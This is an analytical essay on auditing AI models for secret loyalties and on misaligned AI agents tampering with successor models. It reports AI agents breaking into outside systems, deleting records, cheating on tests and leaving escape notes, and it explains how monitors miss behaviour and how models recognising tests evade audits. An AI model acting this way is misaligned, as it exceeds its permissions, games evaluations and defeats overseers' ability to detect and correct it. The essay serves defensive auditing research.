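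A misaligned agent could also lead to a misaligned successor without passing on its own goals. If it slowed down or subverted research on reducing misalignment, the next model might be misaligned in some other way. An auditor who looked only for a goal shared by both models would miss this.

Passing on a specific goal is harder. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that a human attacker, much like a developer, has to work out how to give a model exactly the intended goal. A misaligned AI would have the same problem. If each attempt to pass the goal to a successor had a 70% chance of success, the goal would survive four generations less than a quarter of the time. A very capable AI might do better, and one that expected the company to replace it anyway might accept poor odds.

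Nobody appears to have publicly shown a complete cycle. The closest example may be a model inside OpenAI that left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints, according to a Reuters report quoted in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Such notes are much weaker than altered training data because a later model would have to find and follow them.

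### Insiders in all but name

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (June 2026), a memo by researchers from Apollo and the AI Policy Network, argues that the US government should manage AI models much as it manages staff with security clearances. US policy defines insider risk by authorised access and actions that harm national security, whether or not the harm is intended. Models on military networks already have authorised access. In experiments, models have blackmailed people, sabotaged work, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and lied about what they were doing. The memo concludes that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders, though most of the government's insider-risk rules refer only to people.

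The memo concerns government agencies and contractors, and it warns that models may not behave in real use as they do in adversarial experiments. Its comparison of models to employees fits the harm better than the remedies. A prison sentence may deter an employee but won't deter a model. An agency may also run thousands of copies of a model, all with the same flaw, while an employee is only one person. But the agency can record everything a model does and rerun it from any point with one detail changed.

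Inside AI companies, access has grown quickly. The table gives the main figures from Pistillo and colleagues, with the company statement behind each.

| Measure | Figure | Company statement | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code that AI wrote | More than 90% at Anthropic | Announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Measures quantity, not importance |
| Research that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Anthropic's measurements of the pace of AI development | People still supervise and approve |
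| Agent activity that reaches human reviewers at OpenAI | 0.001% to 0.01% | Account of how OpenAI monitors its coding agents, March 2026 | An inference by Pistillo and colleagues; coding agents only |
| Agent activity that people review at Anthropic | 0.00005% to 0.0001% | Risk report of August 2026 and the same measurements | Their calculation; most-used internal platform only |

Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's work) each week, which is one or two in every thousand. That implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts. People read about 50 of them, or at most one in a million.

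Automated systems check far more. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a monitor checks every action on that platform before it takes effect, and that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions Anthropic analysed in August. But AI does much of this monitoring, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share the agents' blind spots or collude with them. People can also be slow to act on a warning. When one of OpenAI's agents reached an outside chatbot in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the run.

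The 26% figure is a rough estimate of the share of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude "leads," meaning that it completes most of the work from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic based the estimate on Slack messages and other internal records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to assess AI's own work.

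Supervision may not give people much control, either. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. They do not say how often people would have chosen it without the agent's advice, so the size of the agent's influence is uncertain. Still, a misaligned agent might not need to alter the training data if it could persuade the researchers to make the wrong decision.

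Banerjee and Aarne classed misaligned AI as a near-future threat because they thought current models probably lacked the ability to tamper with a successor. Agents at the leading companies now have much of the access they would need to do so. The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence about whether any of them would use that access to tamper with a successor.

### What the break-ins reveal about motive

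Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside partner built all four tests. In each one, the model was told to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target, and was told that it had no internet access. Because of a mistake in the set-up, it did have access.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside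 systems after failing to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described the first three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. It now regards that account as too generous. Its investigators reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record after changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

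Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide the behaviour. Anthropic has an interest in reaching that conclusion about its own models, but it has released the Mythos 5 record for others to examine, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four cases.

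In July 2026, OpenAI models without their usual safeguards also broke into an outside company's systems after escaping from a test environment. The company, Hugging Face, hosts AI tools and data, including the answers to the test the models were taking. According to Transformer, OpenAI said the models had cheated on the test. Another OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them on GitHub. Pistillo and colleagues also cite press reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies and that Meta's AI hacked one.

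Where the companies have reported a motive, the agents were trying to do well on a test. None of the agents is known to have planted a loyalty in another model. If a ranking multiplies an actor's chances of attempting to plant a loyalty, succeeding, and escaping notice, these incidents mostly raise the last two for misaligned AI. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. One set of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

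An AI agent with no plan for its successors might still tamper with one if that helped it finish a task, which is one way such agents make an attempt more likely. For example, a reckless agent told to make the next model score well on a safety test could leak the answers into that model's training data, and the score would then no longer show whether the model was safe.

### Are loyalties easier to defend against?

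Banerjee argues, for five reasons, that defending against secret loyalties is strictly easier than defending against misalignment. If he is right, the same amount of testing should achieve more against human principals, which would be a reason not to rank misaligned AI alongside them.

A method for installing a loyalty may also supply a way to detect it. Defenders with as much skill and computing power as the attacker could install the same loyalty in a copy of the model, study the traces it leaves and look for them in other models. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, and says only that it is possible to pair an installation method with a detection method. Lamerton and Roger built their loyal models themselves, but their automated auditors still did poorly at finding the loyalty. Researchers can also build misaligned models deliberately, though these may not resemble one that became misaligned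 by accident.

His proposal to monitor what staff tell the company's AI researcher gives defenders a clearer advantage, at least against engineers. It helps less against a misaligned AI, which needs no instructions from staff.

Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are uncorrelated across companies. If Anthropic's model is secretly loyal to someone, OpenAI's probably isn't loyal to the same person, because one principal is unlikely to infiltrate every leading company. A government that suspected one model could therefore have models from several companies check each other's work. Misalignment could defeat this check, because every company may fail at alignment if it is very hard. All of them may succeed if it is very easy, and some would succeed where others failed only if the difficulty were somewhere in between.

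Such a check is much more valuable if the models' risks of being compromised are independent. Suppose three companies' models each have a 10% chance of being compromised. The chance that all three are compromised is 0.1% if the risks are independent, but 10% if one common cause would compromise all three.

Secret loyalties in different companies' models can also have a common cause. Developers train on much of the same public text, so documents planted on the web could reach several of them, and they may share a data supplier. Banerjee expects several states to have people inside the leading companies by the time AI automates AI research, which weakens his assumption that no single principal will get into all of them. He also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, which would leave no comparable models to check its own against. The argument works best for executives,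 since the head of one company has little chance of tampering with a rival's model.

Misalignment does seem correlated in the way he fears. Within a year, agents at four competing companies reportedly broke into outside systems. The reasons may have differed, but a defender could hardly treat these companies' models as independent sources of evidence.

Banerjee also argues that defenders need to catch each human attacker only once. A company can dismiss an engineer who planted a loyalty, the courts may prosecute him, and the company can then retrain the model with more confidence. If it catches a misaligned model, the same training process may produce another. He accepts that states are harder to shut out, but he understates the difficulty, because a state that loses one recruit can find another. A company also can't easily dismiss a chief executive who planted a loyalty.

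The last reason is that the possible principals, unlike the possible goals of a misaligned AI, are few enough to list. But Banerjee adds that secret loyalties would probably require predictable kinds of misbehaviour, so auditors could build realistic tests around that misbehaviour. That applies to misaligned AI too, because an AI that wants high test scores and one that wants more computing power may both have reason to keep their developers from changing them.

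Some differences favour the attacker. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes that a human attacker can learn which audits a company uses and keep adjusting the model until it passes them. Ordinary training isn't designed to beat audits. A loyal model also has allies, because its principal may have money, authority and perhaps other loyal models, whereas an AI that wants to make paperclips starts with none. These differences make "strictly easier" too strong. Loyalties do leave more evidence, in access logs and edited data, because somebody had to interfere with the development process from outside.

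An AI that tampers with its successor presents the difficulties of both a human attacker, who can study the audits, and accidental misalignment, where the goal could be almost anything. It already works inside the development process, so there may be no break-in to detect. But it still has to alter something, and a company that keeps reliable records of who changed its training data can search them for edits by AI agents as well as engineers.

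### Testing without a name

When an auditor can't name the principal, they can look for behaviour that would help preserve almost any hidden goal. The table lists three possible signs. Each test has a matched control that gives the model much less reason to interfere.

| Sign | Test | Matched control | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference with successors | The model prepares training data for its own next version | It prepares the same data for another company's model | Carelessness, or a shortcut to a good result |
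| Protection of other AIs | The model reviews a code change that contains a backdoor and bears an AI's name | It reviews the same change under an engineer's name | A habit of trusting code from AI |
| Resistance to correction | The model writes a tool for retraining itself or shutting itself down | It writes the same tool for an unrelated system | Reluctance to leave its present task unfinished |

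A difference between the test and its control would be worth investigating, but it wouldn't reveal the model's goal. In simulations with models from six companies, Anthropic (2026) distinguished between models going along with a harmful request and models acting on their own motives. An auditor would have to make the same distinction by removing any instruction that could explain the behaviour. Rerunning the model with altered evidence, as the investigators did with Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, could help to distinguish a settled aim from recklessness. A reckless model might stop when told plainly that nobody had authorised the change, while one protecting its successor might continue more carefully.

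These tests could also expose loyalty to actors nobody thought to name. Banerjee argues that a planted loyalty usually has to resist correction to survive. If an attacker installs it nine months into a year of training, the last three months may remove it unless the model has also learned to protect it. An attacker could install it at the very end instead, but companies keep training their models after release. A model that quietly weakens the tool for retraining it may therefore be protecting its own goal or a foreign government's, and the auditor can report the behavior without knowing which.

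### "Hacker-Opus" and the limits of standard tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls evaluations for misalignment "nascent". It is easier to test what a model can do than to find out what it will do when it has an opportunity to misbehave.

Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models like "Hacker-Opus", which researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned, from production models. They cite *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, an August 2026 post on Anthropic's alignment blog by Richard Qi and others. Their one-sentence account doesn't name the tests or describe how the model misbehaved. Still, the result shows that passing standard tests is weak evidence of alignment, though tests built around a model's treatment of its successors wouldn't necessarily fail too.

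A separate experiment shows one way that a misaligned model can pass a test for misalignment. Researchers had earlier found that training a model on insecure code could make it hostile in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an attempt to repair such models with further training on helpful, harmless and honest answers. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers in the standard evaluation, but still gave a substantial number when its instructions set up a coding task. GPT-4o showed the same pattern. A company that tested only ordinary conversation would have passed both models and might then have used them to write code. Tests for misaligned AI should therefore take place in the settings where agents help to build models.

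Realistic settings won't be enough if the model can tell they are artificial. Pistillo and colleagues say that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, is increasing. Anthropic encountered this problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the newer models' behaviour on the real internet.

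### One ranked list or a separate programme

The first argument for a single list is that AI agents may have enough access to tamper with the next model. If they write more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic, an assessment of who could do so should include them. Misaligned agents and human insiders could do the same kind of damage by tampering with successor models, and some of the same safeguards work against both, such as records of every change to the training data. The insider-risk memo also recommends adapting existing safeguards to AI. If a company handled misaligned AI in a separate programme, it might underfund that programme or assume that another team was handling the problem.

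Scoring misaligned AI on the scale used for states and executives tells us very little, however, because the chance of an attempt is so uncertain. Suppose an agent that tried to tamper with its successor would have a 30% chance of success and an 80% chance of escaping other defences, and the harm would be 10 out of 10. If the chance of an attempt is 0.001, the score is 0.0024, below the invented terrorist group's. If the chance is 0.5, the score is 1.2, five times the state's. The published evidence doesn't rule out either probability. The harm is also hard to score. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that a loyal AI needs its principal alive and so has reason not to kill everyone, while an AI with goals of its own might have no such restraint.

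An auditor also couldn't use a misaligned AI's high score to decide what to do. A higher rank for a government or an executive means more test conversations built around that actor's interests, but with a misaligned AI there is no such actor to build them around. The tests for interference, protection and resistance are much the same whatever the AI's goal, and any model that helps to build its successor should face them even if the company thinks an attempt is unlikely.

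The two positions are compatible if the company keeps attackers and principals on separate lists. Misaligned AI belongs only on the list of attackers, which determines whose access the company restricts and whose work it checks. Separate tests suit it better than the tests for loyalty to named principals. Whoever runs them should pass the results to the auditors who test for named actors, since a model that resists correction for no apparent reason may be secretly loyal to a person.

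## How is a model tested for loyalty to one named actor, and how well does it work?

An auditor tests a model for loyalty to a government or an executive by comparing how it behaves when that actor stands to gain with how it behaves when a similar actor does. *Black-box* tests use only the model's inputs and outputs, while *white-box* tests also examine its internal workings. Auditors usually start with black-box tests, which need no special access and measure the behaviour that would cause harm.

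### One audit, from start to finish

Suppose an auditor suspects that the invented coding model serves a foreign government, A. The auditor first writes down what A wants, in enough detail to predict what a loyal model would do. A might want other countries to use its companies' equipment in their networks, a rival's software to have flaws, and its own break-ins to go unnoticed. The auditor should do this before seeing the model's answers, because afterward almost any odd answer can look like loyalty.

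The auditor next gives the model situations in which A has something at stake and the honest answer isn't obvious. In one, a hospital group asks whether to buy network equipment from its usual supplier or from a company in A's country. An honest model would also choose A's company if it were far cheaper, so the auditor makes the two bids about equally good. The matched control is the same request with a company from country B in place of A's. B should resemble A in size, technical reputation and relations with the hospital's country, because otherwise the model may have a good reason to treat the two differently.

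The auditor runs both versions many times, varying the hospital, the wording and the order of the bids, because 200 answers to one question reveal little about how the model would answer another. Someone else then scores the answers with the countries' names blanked out. In this test the scorer only records which company the model chose, but if the model had written a security review, the scorer would have to judge how thorough it was, and might be harsher if they knew which country was under suspicion.

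The table gives invented results for 200 conversations of each kind. It also includes results for a version of the model from before the suspected tampering.

| Model | Chose A's company | Chose B's company in the control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 62% | 48% | 14 points |
| Earlier version | 58% | 49% | 9 points |

The suspect model's 14-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the model probably does prefer A's company. With only 30 conversations of each kind, the margin would be about 25 points, and the auditor couldn't rule out a preference for B's company.

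The result is much less alarming given that the earlier version had most of the same preference, perhaps because A's company is better known. The suspect model's gap is only 5 points wider, and the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points. The auditor could run more conversations, or make the choice matter more to A without changing the bids, for example by mentioning that the hospital treats senior military officers. That should make a loyal model favour A's company more strongly, but not a model that was merely trained on good reviews of the company. If the gap did widen, white-box tests could look for signs that the model gives A special weight even in conversations where its answer seems fair.

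### Five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger measured how much it helps auditors to know which actor a model is loyal to. They trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be loyal to one politician. They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model without the examples meant to keep the loyalty narrow. For three more models, they mixed the poisoned examples with ordinary conversations, so that the poisoned examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the training data.

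They then used five techniques to question each model, and repeated them for each of five levels of knowledge an auditor might have. The simplest technique was to ask the model about its loyalty. In others, they wrote the start of the model's answer, or let it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. Each technique had ten prompts, each used three times, which gave 30 answers per technique and 150 per model at each level. The table shows the combined results.

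| What the auditor knew | Detections in the four main models | Detections in the three diluted-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 600 | 0 of 450 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 600 | 0 of 450 |
| The activation condition | 0 of 600 | 0 of 450 |
| The principal | 29 of 600 | 2 of 450 |
| Both the principal and the condition | 62 of 600 | 10 of 450 |

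An answer counted as a detection only if it matched the actual loyalty's principal, condition and behaviour. Vague confessions did not count, because models under this kind of questioning often invent hidden loyalties. Lamerton and Roger checked by hand every answer that a judging model flagged, and rejected about a third of them.

Knowing the condition without the name didn't help the auditor. Direct questioning with the name succeeded in 7% to 17% of attempts on the main models. The untrained versions of the models never produced a detection, even when the auditor supplied everything, so the loyal models weren't just agreeing with whatever name they heard. These results are the best evidence for building audits around named principals, but they come from small samples. The 17% is five answers out of 30, so the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 34%.

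On the diluted-data models, direct questioning succeeded in only 0% to 3% of attempts. That is worrying because an attacker who tampers with a developer's data will probably have to hide a little poisoned text among a lot of ordinary text. These models acted on their loyalty in 55% to 65% of the conversations designed to activate it, nearly as often as the three main loyal models, which did so in about 70%.

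### Automated audits and models that only looked loyal

Most of these techniques try to get the model to reveal its loyalty. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that holds whole conversations with a model and scores its behaviour. They ran 20 audits on each model at each level. Petri's scores barely distinguished the loyal models from untrained ones until they gave it both the principal and the condition. Giving it only the politician's name made no clear difference, although the name had helped a little with direct questions.

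Even when Petri had both pieces of information, loyal-looking behaviour was weak evidence of loyalty by itself. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that hadn't been trained to be loyal looked loyal in 70% of its conversations, compared with 40% for the loyal model of the same size. An auditor who tested only for loyalty to this politician would have accused the wrong model. The model without loyalty training probably looked loyal because a model this small has weak safeguards and will encourage an extremist no matter who benefits.

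Matched controls are meant to solve this problem. Lamerton and Roger repeated the fully informed audit of the 7-billion-parameter model, replacing the real principal with each of four other politicians. Petri's scores were higher for the real principal on three of four measures. The five questioning techniques had a detection rate of 18% for the real principal and 4% to 8% for the others, based on 50 answers each. The margins of error overlap, so this is decent evidence of loyalty to one person but not proof. Swapping politicians revealed nothing when Petri was given only the name.

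The choice of control can change an audit's conclusion. The model trained without examples to keep it narrow also acted loyally in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, though Lamerton and Roger think the judging model's errors inflated that number. Most of those cases involved politicians who resembled the principal. The model acted loyally in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them and in none of 11 about another. An auditor who used only the first politician as a control might have cleared the model, while one who used only the second might have concluded that it served a single person, when it had learned to favour a whole political camp. Using several controls is safer, including some who closely resemble the suspected principal and some who don't.

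The comparison works very well if the auditor tests the right situation. In conversations that Lamerton and Roger designed around the activation condition, the three main models behaved loyally towards the real principal about 70% of the time and towards other politicians at most 1% of the time. With that gap, ten conversations of each kind would almost certainly expose the loyalty. The hard part was working out when the model would act on it. A model could help a politician in many ways, and few auditors would start by checking whether it urges his angriest supporters towards violence.

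It is unclear how far these results apply to leading models, because all the models tested were small by current standards and shared one narrow loyalty to one person. A broader loyalty would affect more situations, giving an auditor more chances to notice it, but a more capable model might be better at choosing when to act on it.

### Checking the training data

Searching a model's training data doesn't require a suspected actor. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random conversations from each diluted dataset for how concerning they were as training material. In the dataset with the most poison, 5 of the 7 conversations with the worst rating were poisoned, compared with 3 of 5 in the next dataset and 1 of 3 in the last.

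The monitor missed many of the poisoned conversations. A random hundred conversations from the first dataset should contain about 12 poisoned ones, and the monitor gave only five of them the worst rating. But it doesn't have to catch them all, because one training example in which an assistant helps to plan political violence should be enough to start an investigation.

The data check worked because the poison was so blatant. Lamerton and Roger accept that subtler methods could evade it, as the innocent-looking answers in Phantom Transfer mostly did. The version of their paper accepted for ICML calls data monitoring and white-box auditing "likely necessary complements" to black-box tests. A ministry that buys a finished model usually can't see the training data, so it would have to rely on the developer to check it.

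### From auditing games to automated investigators

Researchers were testing audits on models with hidden goals before anyone built a secretly loyal one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, then asked four teams to find this objective without telling them what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. Lamerton and Roger report that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but methods that examined its internal workings could recover the objective.

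The game showed that auditors can find a hidden objective without knowing what to look for. However, that objective served no particular actor, and the game is hard to repeat because people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested it on 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a secret loyalty to Russia, in which the model subtly favoured the country's geopolitical interests when discussing policy.

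The investigator knew neither the behaviour nor the principal. It could make up to ten guesses after each investigation, and it succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best extra tool, which generated many varied pieces of text for the model to continue. These averages overstate how well the investigator detects secret loyalties, because they include behaviours such as constant flattery, which appear in almost any conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues say that ordinary prompting often failed to bring out the Russian loyalty at all.

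The success rate also depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Some had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from examples of it, and all were then trained not to confess. For the hardest group, which had learned from examples and received the stronger training against confessing, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a model that a capable attacker has tampered with. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, dates from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better.

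Some of the failures may be due more to the test models than to the investigator, because an audit can hardly find a loyalty that rarely affects what a model does. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* describes a 2026 screening of 13 of these behaviours, including the Russian loyalty, in a smaller Qwen model. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than an untrained model did. Only seven of the 13 passed.

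Another of Sheshadri and colleagues' models better illustrates how matched controls can help. It gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this on its own. When it used a tool that had the model write messages from imaginary users, many of those users said they worked at Anthropic. With that name to test, the investigator could easily compare how the model treated people from different AI companies. It identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

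*A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, a post by a participant in a July 2026 hackathon, reports a similar pattern. A model with 7 billion parameters denied having any loyalty when asked, but then recommended strict scrutiny for one company and made excuses for another in otherwise identical scenarios. The post gives no sample sizes and nobody has reviewed the work, so it is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence that the method works.

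Asking a model about its own loyalties is unreliable even when the model isn't trying to hide them. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes asking 22 yes-or-no questions of Llama 3.3 and a version of it with a known hidden objective. It concludes that the error rate of such self-reports is often too high for real audits, and that the model may not be able to observe its own objectives accurately. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that what automated auditors draw out of a model can depend on the context the auditors are given, so two audits of the same model for loyalty to the same principal may disagree because their instructions were worded differently.

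### Looking inside the model

White-box tests could in principle find a dormant loyalty. A common method is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict something about the model, such as whether it is lying. Lamerton and Roger expect white-box methods to do better than their own tests, partly because earlier probes could detect ordinary backdoors.

The most direct test of this on secret loyalties comes from *LoyalLens*, an unreviewed code repository by a developer known as 2vane. *LoyalLens* reports a probe that perfectly separated a loyal model from a clean one, even on prompts unrelated to the principal. Both models were trained from the same small Qwen model on almost identical data, which differed only in about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) of the answers. The result also held for a second family of models.

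The perfect score depends on having that clean twin. Any two models trained differently will differ internally, and 2vane argues that the difference here must be the loyalty because nothing else in the training differed. An auditor with one suspect model has no such twin. The developer may have an earlier version, but it will differ in many ways unrelated to loyalty. The probe also failed to transfer from one principal to another, so an auditor would have to build a loyal model and a clean one for each principal on the list.

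LoyalLens also tries to distinguish favouring a principal from acting on its behalf. It measures how much a model favours the principal overall, and how much this favouritism grows with the principal's stake in a decision. In both families of models, it found favouritism that did not grow with the stake. If that is right, these models had a preference more than a loyalty in Kwon's strict sense, and the perfect detection score is little evidence that the test would detect models that pursue a principal's interests strategically.

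*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs no twin. It compares the suspect model with a panel of other models and looks for internal activity that the other models' activity doesn't explain. Researchers planted three objectives in Mistral and Qwen models, one of which was to promote an invented dessert brand. The features they isolated were 5 to 22 times as active when the model was pursuing its objective as in the matched controls. When they suppressed those features strongly enough, the behaviour disappeared.

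That last step is valuable because it shows that the features help to cause the behaviour. But the researchers already knew which prompts would bring out the objective. As with Lamerton and Roger's models, a tester first has to find the right situation. The method might work best for investigating the cause of a suspicious difference that a black-box test has already found.

White-box tools haven't consistently beaten simpler ones. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, they helped with the models that were easiest to audit, but on average made results slightly worse for models trained more strongly not to confess. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to confess to misbehaviour they hadn't been trained to show, and the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes on models that lie about a hidden goal, describes the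 results of direct comparisons between probes and black-box monitors as mixed. Probes did at least as well on several tasks, such as detecting strategic dishonesty.

### False alarms on a long list

An auditor who tests for many actors will probably accuse some of them wrongly. Suppose a model is loyal to nobody, and an auditor tests it for loyalty to 25 actors, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72%. With 2,000 technical insiders on the list, the auditor should expect about 100 false alarms.

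A single positive result is weak evidence if loyalties are rare. Suppose 1% of models are loyal to a particular government, and the test catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 models, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 495, so only about one in seven flagged models would be loyal.

The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate by the 25 tests gives each test a 0.2% chance of a false alarm, which brings the chance of any false alarm on the whole list back to about 5%. In the example of the 10,000 models, about four in five accusations would then be correct. But the stricter standard requires more conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 48% to 62%, as in the hospital example, an auditor needs about 195 conversations of each kind at the ordinary standard and about 385 at the stricter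 one. For 25 principals, the total rises from fewer than 10,000 conversations to more than 19,000.

The auditor can instead test for loyalty to all 25 actors at the ordinary standard, then retest the few that come back positive. If the model is loyal to nobody, the chance that any false alarm survives both rounds is about 6%. A real loyalty has to show up in both rounds, so each round needs somewhat more conversations, about 255 of each kind per actor. The total is roughly 13,400 conversations, nearly a third fewer than under the stricter standard. The second round must use new situations, because repeating the old ones would repeat any flaw in them.

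These calculations account only for chance. A model may also treat an actor differently for an innocent reason, such as respect for a well-known company, and a larger sample makes that difference look more convincing. To account for such differences, the auditor needs several controls and, if possible, a clean version of the model. Scoring can also produce false accusations. When Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of their judging model's verdicts, they found five mistakes, all of them false accusations. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) instructs blind auditors to commit to the most likely hidden behaviour "even if the evidence is weak". That suits a research exercise where most models have something to find, but it would produce many false accusations in an audit of ordinary models.

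### What a clean result is worth

A test that finds no loyalty sets only an upper limit on how often the model might show it, and only in the situations tested. If a model shows no loyalty in 30 answers, it might still show it in up to about 11% of similar answers. With 150 answers, the limit falls to between 2% and 3%. A buyer can use these limits to judge how thorough the audit was, but can't judge that from "no loyalty found" alone.

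Those limits depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in real use, which a model with evaluation awareness may not do. Lamerton and Roger designed their model's loyalty with this in mind, making evidence that the situation was real one of its activation conditions. This may partly explain why Petri brought out the behaviour less often than their own conversations did, though they attribute the difference to unfamiliar situations.

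An audit needs many more conversations if the model recognises even some of the tests. Suppose a loyal model would favour A's company by 14 points in real use but behaves honestly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the gap shrinks to 7 points, and the auditor needs about four times as many conversations to detect it. If it recognises 90% of them, the gap is 1.4 points and the auditor needs about a hundred times as many, or nearly 20,000 of each kind for one principal. If it recognises all of them, the auditor can't detect the loyalty this way, however many conversations they run.

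Matched controls offer some protection, because a model that recognises the test and the control equally often will show a smaller gap between them but not a false one. This protection fails if the suspect's name makes the test easier to recognise. A request to assess a security flaw that would benefit a country's intelligence service may look more like a test when the country is Russia than when it is Portugal. The model could then behave well in the conversations meant to reveal a loyalty to Russia.

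Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 break-in, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment wasn't real. An auditor could have overestimated what the models would do on the real internet by counting those actions without reading the reasoning, or underestimated it by dismissing them all as play-acting.

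A model can recognise a test without writing that down, so reading its reasoning won't always show whether it has. Researchers have begun to build models with this trait to study it, as in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 attempt by Hua and others to make models that recognise tests act as they would in real use, by altering their internal activity. An auditor could run the hospital example with and without such a change. If the preference for A's company appeared only when the model no longer seemed to recognise the test, that would be much stronger evidence of concealment than the preference alone.

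Auditors without white-box access can make their tests harder for a model to recognise by starting from real requests. With users' permission, a developer could rerun past requests, such as choosing a supplier or reviewing code, with one company's name changed. The model would see the untidy documents and half-explained problems that customers send. This works best for loyalties that affect everyday work. It can't reproduce a rare opportunity, such as the week a company trains its next model, because there are few real requests like that to copy.

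## How should testing effort be divided among the candidates?

Spending every testing hour on the top-ranked candidate would waste many of those hours, because each further hour spent on one loyalty tends to find less than the hour before. If that candidate is a foreign government, the first conversations cover the situations in which a model would be most likely to help it, and later ones cover unlikely situations or repeat earlier tests. At some point, an hour spent on the second candidate becomes more useful than another hour on the first.

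### A formula from submarine hunting

The US Navy faced a similar problem in the Second World War, when it had to decide where to look for enemy submarines. The mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out how to divide a limited search between areas. His report was confidential, but he later published the theory in a series of papers ending with Koopman (1957). Lawrence Stone extended it in the 1970s, and the US Coast Guard's rescue-planning software relies on it. The basic idea is to start with the most likely place and try elsewhere after enough failed attempts. People do this when they lose their keys, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) notes that the mathematics supports the habit.

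Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives Koopman's results by assuming that the searcher follows a random path. The searcher increasingly crosses water already searched, so the chance of finding the target rises more and more slowly and never reaches 100%.

To apply this to loyalty tests, replace areas of sea with candidates and distance travelled with hours of testing. Each candidate has a weight *w*, which reflects how likely and how harmful a loyalty to them would be. The effectiveness of the tests is *a*, and the time spent is *t* hours. The company then chooses the hours that maximise the sum, over all candidates, of

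*w* × (1 − exp(−*a* × *t*))

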